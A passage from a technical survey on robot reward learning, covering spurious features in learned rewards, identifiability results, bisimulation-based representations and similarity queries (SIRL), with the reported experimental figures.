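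Each task came with a true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert. They produced trajectories of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 preferences. They then trained a network with two hidden layers to learn a reward from these preferences, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward.

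In Reacher, five of the input's 13 numbers are enough to compute the true reward, which depends on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and on the torques at the two joints. The other eight are distractors: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joints' angular velocities, and the target's coordinates.

In each pair of results below, the first figure is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

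| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

In every task, reinforcement learning found behaviour with a much higher learned reward than the good policy, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the optimisation.

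The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher true reward, so the network had learned a small positive slope for velocity. This did little harm on the training trajectories, where velocities were modest, but the spinning arm moved so far outside that range that the velocity term outweighed everything else. The same learned reward correctly ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost linearly as they added them back.

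The result was different in the feeding task, where removing the distractors didn't appear to help. Almost all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed gap between spoon and mouth predicted the reward nearly as well as the distance did. The network learned to minimize the signed gap, which meant moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The gap is a relevant feature by any test, but the network had learned the wrong function of it, so even a perfect list of relevant features would not fix this fault.

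A related limit appeared in Itch Scratching. Scratching requires contact, limited force and movement of the contact point, all at once. The input contained enough information to detect this, but the network still failed with more data, a larger model and no distractors. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched.

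### Noisy answers and hidden features

The researchers also simulated less reliable people. One answered with Bradley-Terry noise, another gave less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory, a third skipped any pair in which both trajectories were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. With Bradley-Terry noise, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet adding more of this data appeared to lower performance. The person who skipped pairs made no mistakes, but their omissions removed comparisons between bad trajectories, which a learner may need to recognise bad behaviour that a planner could happen to produce.

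The shift shows up in the EPIC distance between learned and true rewards, where 0 is best. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the states used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the states the policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). Similarly, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states (0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on the policy's states (0.707 against 0.598).

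Hiding relevant features did even more damage. In the Feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when information about the food was removed from the learned reward's inputs. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The learned reward had shifted some weight to a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which matter to the task. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so that view was enough to perform the task but not to learn its reward. The 97% is far above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that results for this task depend heavily on the set-up.

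The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish each policy's states and actions from those in the training data, and used it to estimate how far the two diverged. In Feeding, hiding the food raised the estimate from 4.7 to 45.7, while removing distractors, which were not the main problem in that task, raised it only to 7.0. In Itch Scratching, removing distractors lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6.

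Performance got worse when the classifier's estimate was subtracted from the reward to penalise the policy for leaving the training data. The policy apparently learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well. This result applies only to this particular penalty, and a classifier that kept training along with the policy might have been harder to exploit.

### A glass of water in a gridworld

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti's *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* introduces a smaller test bed, Confusing Minigrid, with six tasks in which an agent moves around a grid. In three tasks, the agent has to reach a goal square while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water is calm only once it has arrived, so the learned reward may favor calm water instead of reaching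 the goal. An agent trained on that reward can earn it by standing still anywhere.

In the other three tasks, the irrelevant feature is position or colour. The goal usually appears in one place during training, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow, but these patterns don't hold at test time. Chen and colleagues also limited low-reward trajectories to 10% of the data, since people who operate real machines avoid serious failures. This makes the benchmark more realistic but the problem harder, because the failures are the examples that can show calm water without success.

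Their remedy, IMPEC, keeps a list of trajectories sorted from best to worst. The reward model is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, which represents its remaining uncertainty. IMPEC picks the trajectory whose place in the list would reduce that uncertainty most, then requests comparisons until it finds the place. In a list of 30, about five well-chosen comparisons can show how the new trajectory ranks against all the others. The selection rule ought to favour informative cases, such as an agent that stopped halfway, because a reward based on calm water and one based on arrival will score it very differently.

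With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning on all six tasks. In the task where a row of lava blocks the way, IMPEC averaged 17.7 over five runs and standard preference learning averaged 8.7. The statistical support is modest, with p-values of 0.01 for one task, between 0.08 and 0.10 for three, and 0.26 and 0.37 for the other two. Every method did badly on the task with the p-value of 0.37.

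A further comparison used 25 runs for each version of the method. Standard learning failed in six runs and IMPEC in two (p = 0.08). IMPEC without the sorted list also failed in six, so choosing informative questions was not enough by itself. Standard learning still succeeded in the other 19 runs. When the data leave several rewards almost equally good, the random starting point can affect which one the network finds, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

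### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication on robot tasks. A simulated arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour for a given task, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the training colours and on the swapped colours, averaged over three runs.

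| Task | Input: object states | Input: camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% → 54% | 83% → 17% |
| Push | 100% → 99% | 100% → 61% |
| Place | 100% → 83% | 98% → 46% |
| Pull | 100% → 87% | 100% → 5% |

A model that ignored both size and colour would score about 50%, so the 5% for pulling from images means that the model almost always followed colour. With object states as input, the damage ranged from severe to negligible under the same perfect correlation. This fits the idea that the data don't determine which feature the model follows, and that details of the model and task do. In another simulated test, where background colour correlated with better trajectories, swapping the colours reduced accuracy to 23% on one task and 11% on the other.

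Text reward models can have the same fault. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained one to find the odd one out among five foods, where the other four always came from the same category, such as fruit. The model appears to have learned to pick whatever wasn't a fruit. On other categories, it often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

None of the robot studies here that learned a reward used a real robot or real people's preferences. Programs produced the labels, and in the colour tests the researchers deliberately made the correlation perfect. These studies show that the fault occurs readily when the data permit it, but they don't show how often ordinary data from people are this misleading. The bookshelf experiment used a real arm and an imperfect correlation, but its robot copied actions rather than learning a reward.

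### Whether more data would help

These might simply be cases of too little data. Tien and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and measured the success rates of the resulting policies.

| Comparisons | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 5% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 10% | 60% | 1% |

More data helped a lot in Feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal must run forwards, the learned reward was wrong with the smallest dataset and roughly right with the two larger ones. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. Chen and colleagues found that standard learning in the lava task became as consistent as IMPEC with ten times as many comparisons, but some runs still failed with six times as many.

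The lamp example suggests why the results differ. The predicted difference in reward between two paths can be written as

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(Δ₁ − Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in the two features. The answers carry information about w₁ − w₂, and so about which feature deserves the credit, only when Δ₁ and Δ₂ differ. A million comparisons with the lamp beside the laptop contribute nothing. One comparison between paths A and B after the lamp has moved contributes something at once: the correct weights (2, 0) give a 77% chance that the person picks A, and the learned weights (1, 1) give 43%. Ten such answers would typically favour the correct weights by about eleven to one.

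If a small share of the data breaks the correlation, collecting more data will eventually supply enough of these useful cases. Chen and colleagues' data contained some failures, so ten times the data meant roughly ten times as many failures to learn from. In the coloured-cube experiments the correlation was perfect, and raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved ordinary models only marginally. Training on four tasks together, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, helped more. Accuracy on swapped colours rose from 17% to 53% for picking from images and from 5% to 59% for pulling. The gains were incomplete, perhaps because the model also received a description of each task and could still learn a different colour rule for each one.

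Other recent work also suggests that the choice of data matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports better rewards in simulation when the robot requests demonstrations about the features it is least sure of. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) found that changing the scene can break some spurious correlations that moving the robot alone cannot.

Breaking the correlation may still not be enough. Tien and colleagues collected preferences about the policy's own behaviour, which should include the trajectories that expose the fault. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old data, and continued training. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They called this a preliminary exploration, and the new comparisons may have had too little influence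 relative to the old ones. Even so, it is the most direct evidence that a robot may not correct its reward just by asking for preferences about its latest behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues prove a related result by constructing problems in which choosing the best action under the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of expected reward at every sample size. Their remedy is pessimism, which means giving lower scores to actions that the data cover poorly. It works if the data cover good behaviour well enough, which they don't in the lamp example. Suppose a pessimistic robot gives each path its worst score under any weights between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Path A gets 0 and path B gets 0.8, so this robot also takes path B, which is nearer the laptop.

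### What unlimited data could identify

Other theoretical work studies what a robot could learn from unlimited, perfectly modelled data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes simple ambiguities, such as constant rewards and changes of scale, from a more troublesome kind, in which the observed behaviour is optimal under two substantively different rewards. The ambiguity created by spurious features is of this second kind.

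Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward when there are finitely many states and actions. If a person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model compared every possible pair of trajectory fragments often enough, the answers would determine the reward for every transition that can occur. The obstacle is therefore that real datasets contain a tiny and lopsided selection of the possible pairs, rather than the form of a preference query.

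Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. An optimal demonstrator never visits most states. The only constraint on the reward in those states is that it must not make leaving the demonstrated path worthwhile. A noisily optimal demonstrator eventually visits every reachable state. But if the robot and the person never move the lamp in training, scenes with the lamp elsewhere are unreachable, and even infinitely many demonstrations leave the reward for those scenes undetermined.

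Random outcomes add another ambiguity. Suppose that carrying the mug quickly spills it 10% of the time, and that the true reward is 1 for a safe arrival and −10 for a spill. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. A false reward of −1 for a safe arrival and +8 for a spill has the same average, so it explains the same demonstrations. On a bumpier route where half the mugs spill, the average is −4.5 under the true reward and +3.5 under the false one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the old demonstrations can have any average value. This result applies only when the reward depends on the action's outcome as well as on the state and the action chosen.

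Demonstrations from several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine a reward up to an added constant. The result assumes that people choose with a particular kind of randomness. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the environments differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix, which an engineer can check if the environments' dynamics are known. The paper also shows that a short list of features makes this condition easier to meet. But its theorem for features assumes that no feature is a weighted sum of the others across all states and actions, which is false if a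 lamp is always beside the laptop.

Rolland and colleagues also found a case that no number of demonstrators can resolve. Some variables, such as the weather, change over time without any influence from the agent or the rest of its surroundings. A reward could include a bonus for sunshine, and nobody's behaviour would reveal it, because nothing they do affects the weather. The bonus is harmless for the same reason, but it becomes harmful if a later robot can influence the variable. For example, a robot that learned to value a bright room from demonstrations in daylight would behave normally until it could reach a light switch.

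## Which behaviours a representation should treat as the same

If a representation gives two trajectories the same numbers, every reward built on it gives them the same score. Designing a representation therefore means deciding which trajectories to treat as the same. Ideally, it treats two trajectories as the same exactly when every reward the person might hold, across all their tasks, scores them equally.

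Suppose trajectory D has the feature values (0.2, 0.8) and trajectory E has (0.8, 0.2). A user with weights (1, 1) scores both at 1.0. A network that learns only from this user can predict every answer from the sum of the two features, so it may keep the sum and discard the difference between them. A second user, with weights (1, −1), scores D at −0.6 and E at 0.6. The Bradley-Terry model gives a 77% chance that this user picks E, but a reward built on the sum gives 50%, no matter how many questions the second user answers.

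For linear rewards, a representation should treat D and E as the same only if w·(φ(D) − φ(E)) = 0 for every set of weights w the person might hold. The difference φ(D) − φ(E) is (−0.6, 0.6), so any user who weights the two features unequally will prefer one behaviour to the other. With k relevant features, k users with linearly independent weights are needed to reveal every difference that could matter, which is a reason to train one representation on several people's preferences at once.

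The opposite error is to merge too little. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while holding a mug still, because the mug's position and orientation are fixed by only six numbers. Someone who cares only about the mug would treat trajectories that differ only in the elbow as the same. A representation that includes every joint angle distinguishes them, and if the elbow happened to point outwards in all three demonstrations, the learned reward may favour an outward elbow.

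More varied data can correct the elbow error, but no amount of data can recover the difference between D and E while the representation stays fixed. The ideal representation also depends on which rewards we assume the person might hold. Someone with a vase beside the arm cares where the elbow goes. If we allowed every conceivable reward, the representation could treat only identical trajectories as the same.

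Nobody can list all of a person's possible rewards, so practical methods use other criteria.

| Merge when there is the same… | Irrelevant things it drops | Irrelevant things it may keep | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, after compression and rebuilding | details too small to affect the error much | backgrounds, lighting, elbow position | images |
| Image, apart from chosen alterations | whatever the alterations change | everything else in the image | a list of harmless alterations |
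| Predictable future | random noise | anything that moves predictably | recorded states and actions |
| Reward and future | anything that never affects reward | features that matter only for actions nobody would take | the reward, and experience of what actions do |
| Best action | anything that doesn't change the best action | nothing, in the exact version | the best action in each state |

Most of these criteria apply to single states or images, so they treat two trajectories as the same only if the trajectories match step by step. This is stricter than ideal, because a path that passes the laptop early and one that passes it late may have the same total reward but still be treated as different.

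### Criteria that don't use a reward

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image x into an embedding z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z|x), and the loss is

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction error, often a squared error summed over pixels. The second term penalises q for differing from a fixed distribution p(z), which limits how much information z can carry. Neither term depends on a task. If a mug covers 50 pixels and a television behind it covers 2,000, an encoder with limited capacity can usually reduce the error more by recording what is on the television than by recording the mug.

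*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct images as well as predict rewards. Simulated arms lifted a cube or turned a tap in front of one of 88 real indoor scenes. For each image, the researchers found the five images with the nearest embeddings. With DreamerV3, about 41% of these neighbours had the same background as the original image, compared with 6% to 8% for VIBES, their own method, and about 1% expected by chance.

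Yet DreamerV3 had the higher average score on both tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant and its network was three times as large. A large enough network can evidently record the background and still do the task if it receives the true reward throughout training. A robot that learns from only a dozen preference answers has much less evidence that the background is irrelevant.

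Contrastive learning doesn't rebuild anything. It makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trains the encoder to give copies of the same image similar embeddings. A common loss is

−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/T) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/T)]

where z⁺ comes from another copy of the same image, the sum covers z⁺ and the embeddings of other images, sim measures similarity, and T sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The alterations determine what the encoder learns to ignore. Shifting colours teaches it to merge a red mug with a blue one, which is wrong if the red mug is the person's favourite. The loss also pushes different images apart even when, as Bobu and colleagues point out in *SIRL*, they differ only in some low-level detail that has no bearing on the tasks people care about.

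A third approach trains the representation to predict what happens next. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues) encodes the current state and action, predicts the embedding of the next state, and compares the prediction ŷ with the actual embedding y. One version of the method, REED, uses the loss −cos(ŷ, y), and another uses a contrastive loss that trains the model to pick out the true next state from other candidates. The reward is a linear function of the state-action embedding. The person's preference answers train the reward, but every movement the robot makes helps to train the embedding, which requires no extra answers.

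In a walking task with 50 answers from a simulated teacher, the cosine version of REED reached 66% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 21% for the same preference method without REED. With 500 answers, the figures were 86% and 74%. A side task based on altered images didn't produce the same gains, which supports the researchers' view that the gains came from knowledge of dynamics. The experiments used standard tasks without planted distractors, so they show that REED needs fewer labels but don't show that it removes spurious features.

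Prediction alone is also a weak guide to which features matter. An encoder can minimize the cosine loss by giving every state the same embedding, and the cosine version collapsed on the two object-handling tasks in the main comparison. The contrastive version didn't collapse, but its loss rewards the encoder for keeping anything that helps identify the next state, including a clock on the wall.

### Same reward and same future

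Bisimulation uses reward to decide which states to merge. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. The definition is recursive, so a difference counts if it affects reward at any later step. A full mug and an empty one may earn the same reward now, but they aren't bisimilar if tipping them later would earn different rewards.

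Exact merging has little use where no two situations are exactly alike, which is why Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied approximate merging. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. If the robot follows a fixed policy and its actions have certain outcomes, one version is

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ·d(s′, t′)

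where s′ and t′ are the next states and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Suppose the mug is one step from passing over the laptop, which will cost 3, in state s, but is heading clear of it in state t. If all other rewards are zero and γ is 0.9, the distance is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Now suppose two states differ only in whether a lamp is on, and the lamp affects nothing. Their rewards are equal and the same difference persists at the next step, so d = 0.9d, which makes the distance zero.

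When outcomes are random, the second term becomes a Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more work the farther apart they are.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained a network to produce embeddings with these distances. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), takes random pairs of states and minimises

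(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW)²

where W compares the next embeddings that a learned model predicts for the two states. The network therefore brings states together if their rewards and predicted futures match, even when the images look very different.

The researchers also bound the error from merging states that are only approximately alike. Their version of the metric multiplies the reward difference by 1 − c and the future term by c. Merging states within a distance ε changes the best achievable value by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). With rewards between 0 and 1, γ and c both 0.9, and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, and the maximum possible value is 10. If γ and c are both 0.99, the bound is uninformative because it rises to 200, while the maximum possible value is only 100.

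### How much a known reward lets a robot merge

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sets out five criteria for merging states, of which bisimulation is the strictest. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the results. In the table, an action's value is the total discounted reward expected after taking it, and Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error.

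| What merged states must share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to merged groups (bisimulation) | optimal | optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | optimal | optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy | optimal | optimal |
| The best action and its value | optimal | may not settle, unless the robot explores in a fixed way |
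| The best action only | can be suboptimal | can be suboptimal |

Merging states based only on their best action can fail because their values may differ greatly. Suppose the best action is to go right in both state F, where it earns a reward of 10, and state G, where it earns 1. From an earlier state, the robot can move to F with a penalty of 2 or to G with no penalty. It should choose F, for a total of 8. If it merges F and G and gives the merged state their average value, 5.5, moving to F appears to be worth 3.5 and moving to G appears to be worth 5.5, so the robot goes to G and earns 1.

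This also limits the use of embeddings from robots trained to copy demonstrated actions. These robots are trained with a loss like −log π(a*|z), where a* is the demonstrated action, π is the policy and z is the embedding. The loss doesn't penalize the network for merging states where the demonstrator does the same thing for different reasons, but a reward may need to distinguish them.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the different criteria with a grid world whose states have two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One optional action raises the colour, with a larger penalty at higher colours, and another raises the counter, with a fixed penalty. A representation that preserves the value of every action must include the coordinates and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value can keep only the coordinates, because changing the colour is never worthwhile. One that preserves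 only the best action can keep a single coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy.

### Distracting backgrounds

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated bodies that it had to control from camera images. With plain backgrounds, a method based on reconstruction generally did best. When moving circles were added, DBC performed as well as before, while the other methods began to do worse. With natural video in the background, DBC did substantially better than the others. In a simulated motorway task with realistic scenery, it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for a standard learner working directly from pixels, but it covered 100 metres in only 24% of episodes, compared with 12% for the standard learner.

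Later comparisons have been much less favourable to DBC. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods that learn distances of this kind in 370 combinations of task and noise, and DBC consistently did worst. Two methods without a distance loss did well: SAC, a standard learner, and DeepMDP, which trains its embedding to predict the reward and the next embedding. The greyscale videos common in earlier tests were little harder for these two methods than plain backgrounds, so success against such videos is weak evidence that a method filters out distractions.

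To find out what the distance loss contributed, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on that loss alone while a standard learner collected the data. They measured how well the encoder ignored noise as (N − P)/(N + P), where P is the average distance between embeddings of the same relevant state with different noise, and N is the average distance between embeddings of randomly chosen observations. A perfect encoder scores 1. The distance loss filtered out some noise, but less than training the encoder to predict its own next embedding did. Adding the distance loss to this prediction loss generally gave no further benefit.

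Layer normalisation, a common technique that standardises the embedding's values, often mattered more. On a task where a simulated finger turns an object, it raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, while DBC stayed below 100.

Distances based on the current policy may also fail for a theoretical reason. If the policy reacts to the background, two states that differ only in background can lead to different actions and rewards. The metric then separates them, and the representation keeps the background information. The original metric avoids this by comparing the states under every action, but it is much harder to compute.

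These results count against matching distances more than against the underlying criterion, since DeepMDP also keeps what predicts rewards and future embeddings. VIBES, the method from Freed and colleagues, pursues the same criterion without distances. For each step its objective adds

log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log p*(zₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

The first two terms compare a prediction made from the last embedding and action with one made by a second network from the full history. A large gap between the two predictions means that the embedding has lost information needed to predict future embeddings. The last term requires the embedding to predict the reward.

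On six tasks with moving backgrounds, changing colours and a shifting camera, VIBES averaged 701, against 599 for the best competing method, 277 for DreamerV3 and 68 for DBC. The tests used backgrounds that the robots hadn't seen in training. Replacing the second term, the prediction from the full history, with image reconstruction in the same network lowered the average to 417, although one of the six tasks improved. Removing that term without replacing it lowered the average only to 606, so most of the advantage over reconstruction came from no longer rebuilding the image. The objective doesn't penalise irrelevant information. It relies on the embedding's limited capacity to force that information out, and the researchers' theorems don't prove that this is enough.

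Distance-based methods are also still in use. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) uses one to remove irrelevant visual features from a model that plans by predicting future embeddings, and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses one to guide exploration. The experiments with DBC, VIBES and the methods Luo and colleagues compared all ran in simulation and gave the robot the true reward.

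### When the reward is unknown

A robot that infers a reward from people doesn't have the true reward, so it cannot tell which states are bisimilar. It could use its current estimate, but this would build the estimate's errors into the representation. For example, the faulty mug reward favours closeness to the person and ignores the laptop. Two scenes that differ only in where the laptop stands have the same estimated rewards now and later, so the robot merges them, but it keeps apart scenes where the person sits in different places. The representation then contains the spurious feature and lacks the relevant one, so later answers about the laptop cannot correct a reward built on it.

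Rewards from earlier tasks offer a partial solution. Zhang and colleagues show that a bisimulation representation keeps everything that causally affects the reward it was trained on, so it can be reused for a new reward that depends only on those causes. In their tests, a representation learned for walking also worked for standing and running. It would not work for picking up objects, because the objects don't affect the walking reward. Freed and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in VIBES, whose representation must be relearned when the reward changes.

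Walsh and colleagues combine several earlier tasks and keep a feature if any of them needs it. This comes closer to the ideal of considering every reward the person might hold. Their method keeps or drops whole features, so it would keep both features even for the user with weights (1, 1) and would never merge D and E. But it must start with a list of separate features, and a new task may depend on one that no earlier task needed. Jong and Stone also propose learning what to ignore on easy problems and applying that knowledge to harder ones. They point out that merging by rewards and transitions requires the true model of the environment as well.

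*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) adapts bisimulation to group states by what the robot's actions can affect over time. This needs no reward and can exclude clouds or a video in the background. But a robot can control things that may not matter to the task, such as its elbow, and some things matter even though the robot cannot move them. Freed and colleagues suspect that this is why many methods did badly on a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed target. The robot's actions never affect the target's position, so a representation focused on control may leave it out, just as it may leave out a laptop that the arm only has to avoid. VIBES scored 930 on the task and the best competing method scored 598.

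## Asking people which behaviours are similar

A robot that doesn't know the reward cannot calculate which behaviours its representation should merge, but it can ask a person which ones seem alike. Someone who couldn't list the features they care about can still watch a few movements and group them. Bobu and colleagues built SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) on this ability. They assume that a person finds two behaviours alike if and only if all the features that matter to that person are alike, even when the joint angles and path are quite different.

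In a similarity query, the person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Bobu and colleagues preferred this to asking whether two trajectories are similar, because people differ in how alike two things must be to count as similar, and they are better at relative judgements than absolute ones. A similarity query has three possible answers, so it yields at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, compared with at most one bit for a preference between two trajectories.

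A similarity answer can also reveal a difference that doesn't affect the person's current preferences. For a user who weights the two features equally, the earlier trajectories D (0.2, 0.8) and E (0.8, 0.2) tie with each other and with a third trajectory, F (0.3, 0.7). This user can only answer preference queries about the three at random. But the same user should say that D and F are the most alike, which can teach the robot the distinction it needs to serve a user with weights (1, −1).

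### From answers to an embedding

SIRL trains a network φ that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. The distance d between two trajectories is the sum of the squared differences between their lists. When the person pairs trajectories P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N, the loss for that answer is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

Each term is zero once N is farther away than the chosen partner by at least the margin α. The usual triplet loss has only one such term because one of its three items is a fixed reference point, called the anchor. Neither of the two trajectories the person picks has that role, so SIRL uses each as the anchor in turn.

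Suppose the network currently places trajectory A at (0.1, 0.9), B at (0.2, 0.8) and C at (0.9, 0.9), the person says that A and B are the most alike, and the margin is 1. The squared distances are

- d(A, B) = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02
- d(A, C) = 0.8² + 0² = 0.64
- d(B, C) = 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.50

The two terms are 0.02 − 0.64 + 1 = 0.38 and 0.02 − 0.50 + 1 = 0.52, for a total of 0.90. The network already has the order right, so it could remove the loss just by multiplying every number it outputs by 1.45. If the person had paired A with C instead, the loss would be 2.76 and the same scaling would increase it, so the network would have to rearrange the trajectories.

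This loss can also remove an irrelevant feature, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose the embedding has a third number, for the position of the arm's elbow, which is 0 or 1 at random in each trajectory. On average, this number adds as much to the distance between A and B as to the distance between either of them and C. It still raises the average loss, because a term cannot fall below zero when the elbow number happens to help but has no upper limit when it happens to hurt. Averaged over all eight combinations of elbow positions, the loss for this answer rises from 0.90 to about 1.18, so training can reduce the loss by shrinking the elbow number.

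This argument works only if the elbow varies independently of what the person cares about, so similarity queries need varied scenes just as preference queries do.

After this training, SIRL freezes the embedding and learns rewards from preference queries. For each person or task, it adds a new network that turns the embedding into a reward, and fits that network with the Bradley-Terry model and cross-entropy loss. The robot needs the similarity answers only once, and they can come from many people, because they describe what matters rather than any one person's current preferences.

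### Simulated tests

Bobu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. GridRobot is a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Its input has 19 numbers: the coordinates of nine positions and the robot's final angle. The simulated person cares about the distance to each of the three objects and the size of the angle. JacoRobot is a seven-jointed arm at a table with a laptop and a person, and each trajectory has 2,037 numbers. In this world, the simulated person cares about the gripper's height above the table, how upright it is, its horizontal distance from the laptop, and its distance from the person at the table. This last measure counts a position in front of the person as closer than one at their side.

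The simulated person answered similarity queries by computing the four features for all three trajectories and picking the closest pair. They answered preference queries by comparing rewards that were weighted sums of the same features. The researchers compared SIRL with several other ways of getting a representation, and varied the number of answers N from 100 to 1,000.

| Representation | What it learned from |
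|---|---|
| SIRL | N similarity answers, with or without earlier training as an autoencoder |
| VAE | trajectories alone, as a variational autoencoder |
| SinglePref | N preference answers from one person who weights all four features equally |
| MultiPref | N preference answers divided among 10 or 50 people with different rewards |
| Random | nothing: the network keeps its random starting weights |

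One measure was the error of a linear probe for the four true features. The other was accuracy on unseen preference queries for 20 new rewards, each learned from 10 to 190 preference answers.

In GridRobot, SIRL had the lowest probe error, and 100 similarity answers were enough to learn good rewards. In JacoRobot, 100 answers were too few. SIRL without autoencoder training did no better than a random network, and SIRL with autoencoder training did no better than the autoencoder alone. With more answers, SIRL overtook these baselines, and with 1,000, both versions predicted preferences better than every alternative in both worlds.

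The simulated person judged similarity only by the relevant features, so these simulations test whether a network can recover features from similarity answers when the premise is exactly true. They are a weaker test of whether SIRL removes spurious features. The probe checks only for relevant information, and GridRobot's embedding had six numbers for four features, which leaves room for irrelevant information as well. The test queries also came from the same source as the training queries, so they would not expose reliance on a spurious cue found in both. Bobu and colleagues claim only that SIRL's representations align better than the alternatives with the features people care about.

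### When training made the starting point worse

The random network often did better than the ones first trained on other people's preferences. For every method except SIRL, Bobu and colleagues got better results by letting the embedding keep changing while learning the new reward. The random network was therefore an ordinary reward network trained from scratch.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches features that correlate with people's answers but aren't what they care about, and that correcting a wrong bias is harder than starting with none. The baselines support this. With one person who weights all four features equally, the network only has to learn their sum. Dividing the answers among 50 people covers more rewards, but at N = 1,000 each person gives just 20 answers, and in GridRobot the 50-person version had a higher probe error than the random network. Ten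 people did better there than either one or fifty. With similarity queries, nobody has to choose how many different rewards to sample.

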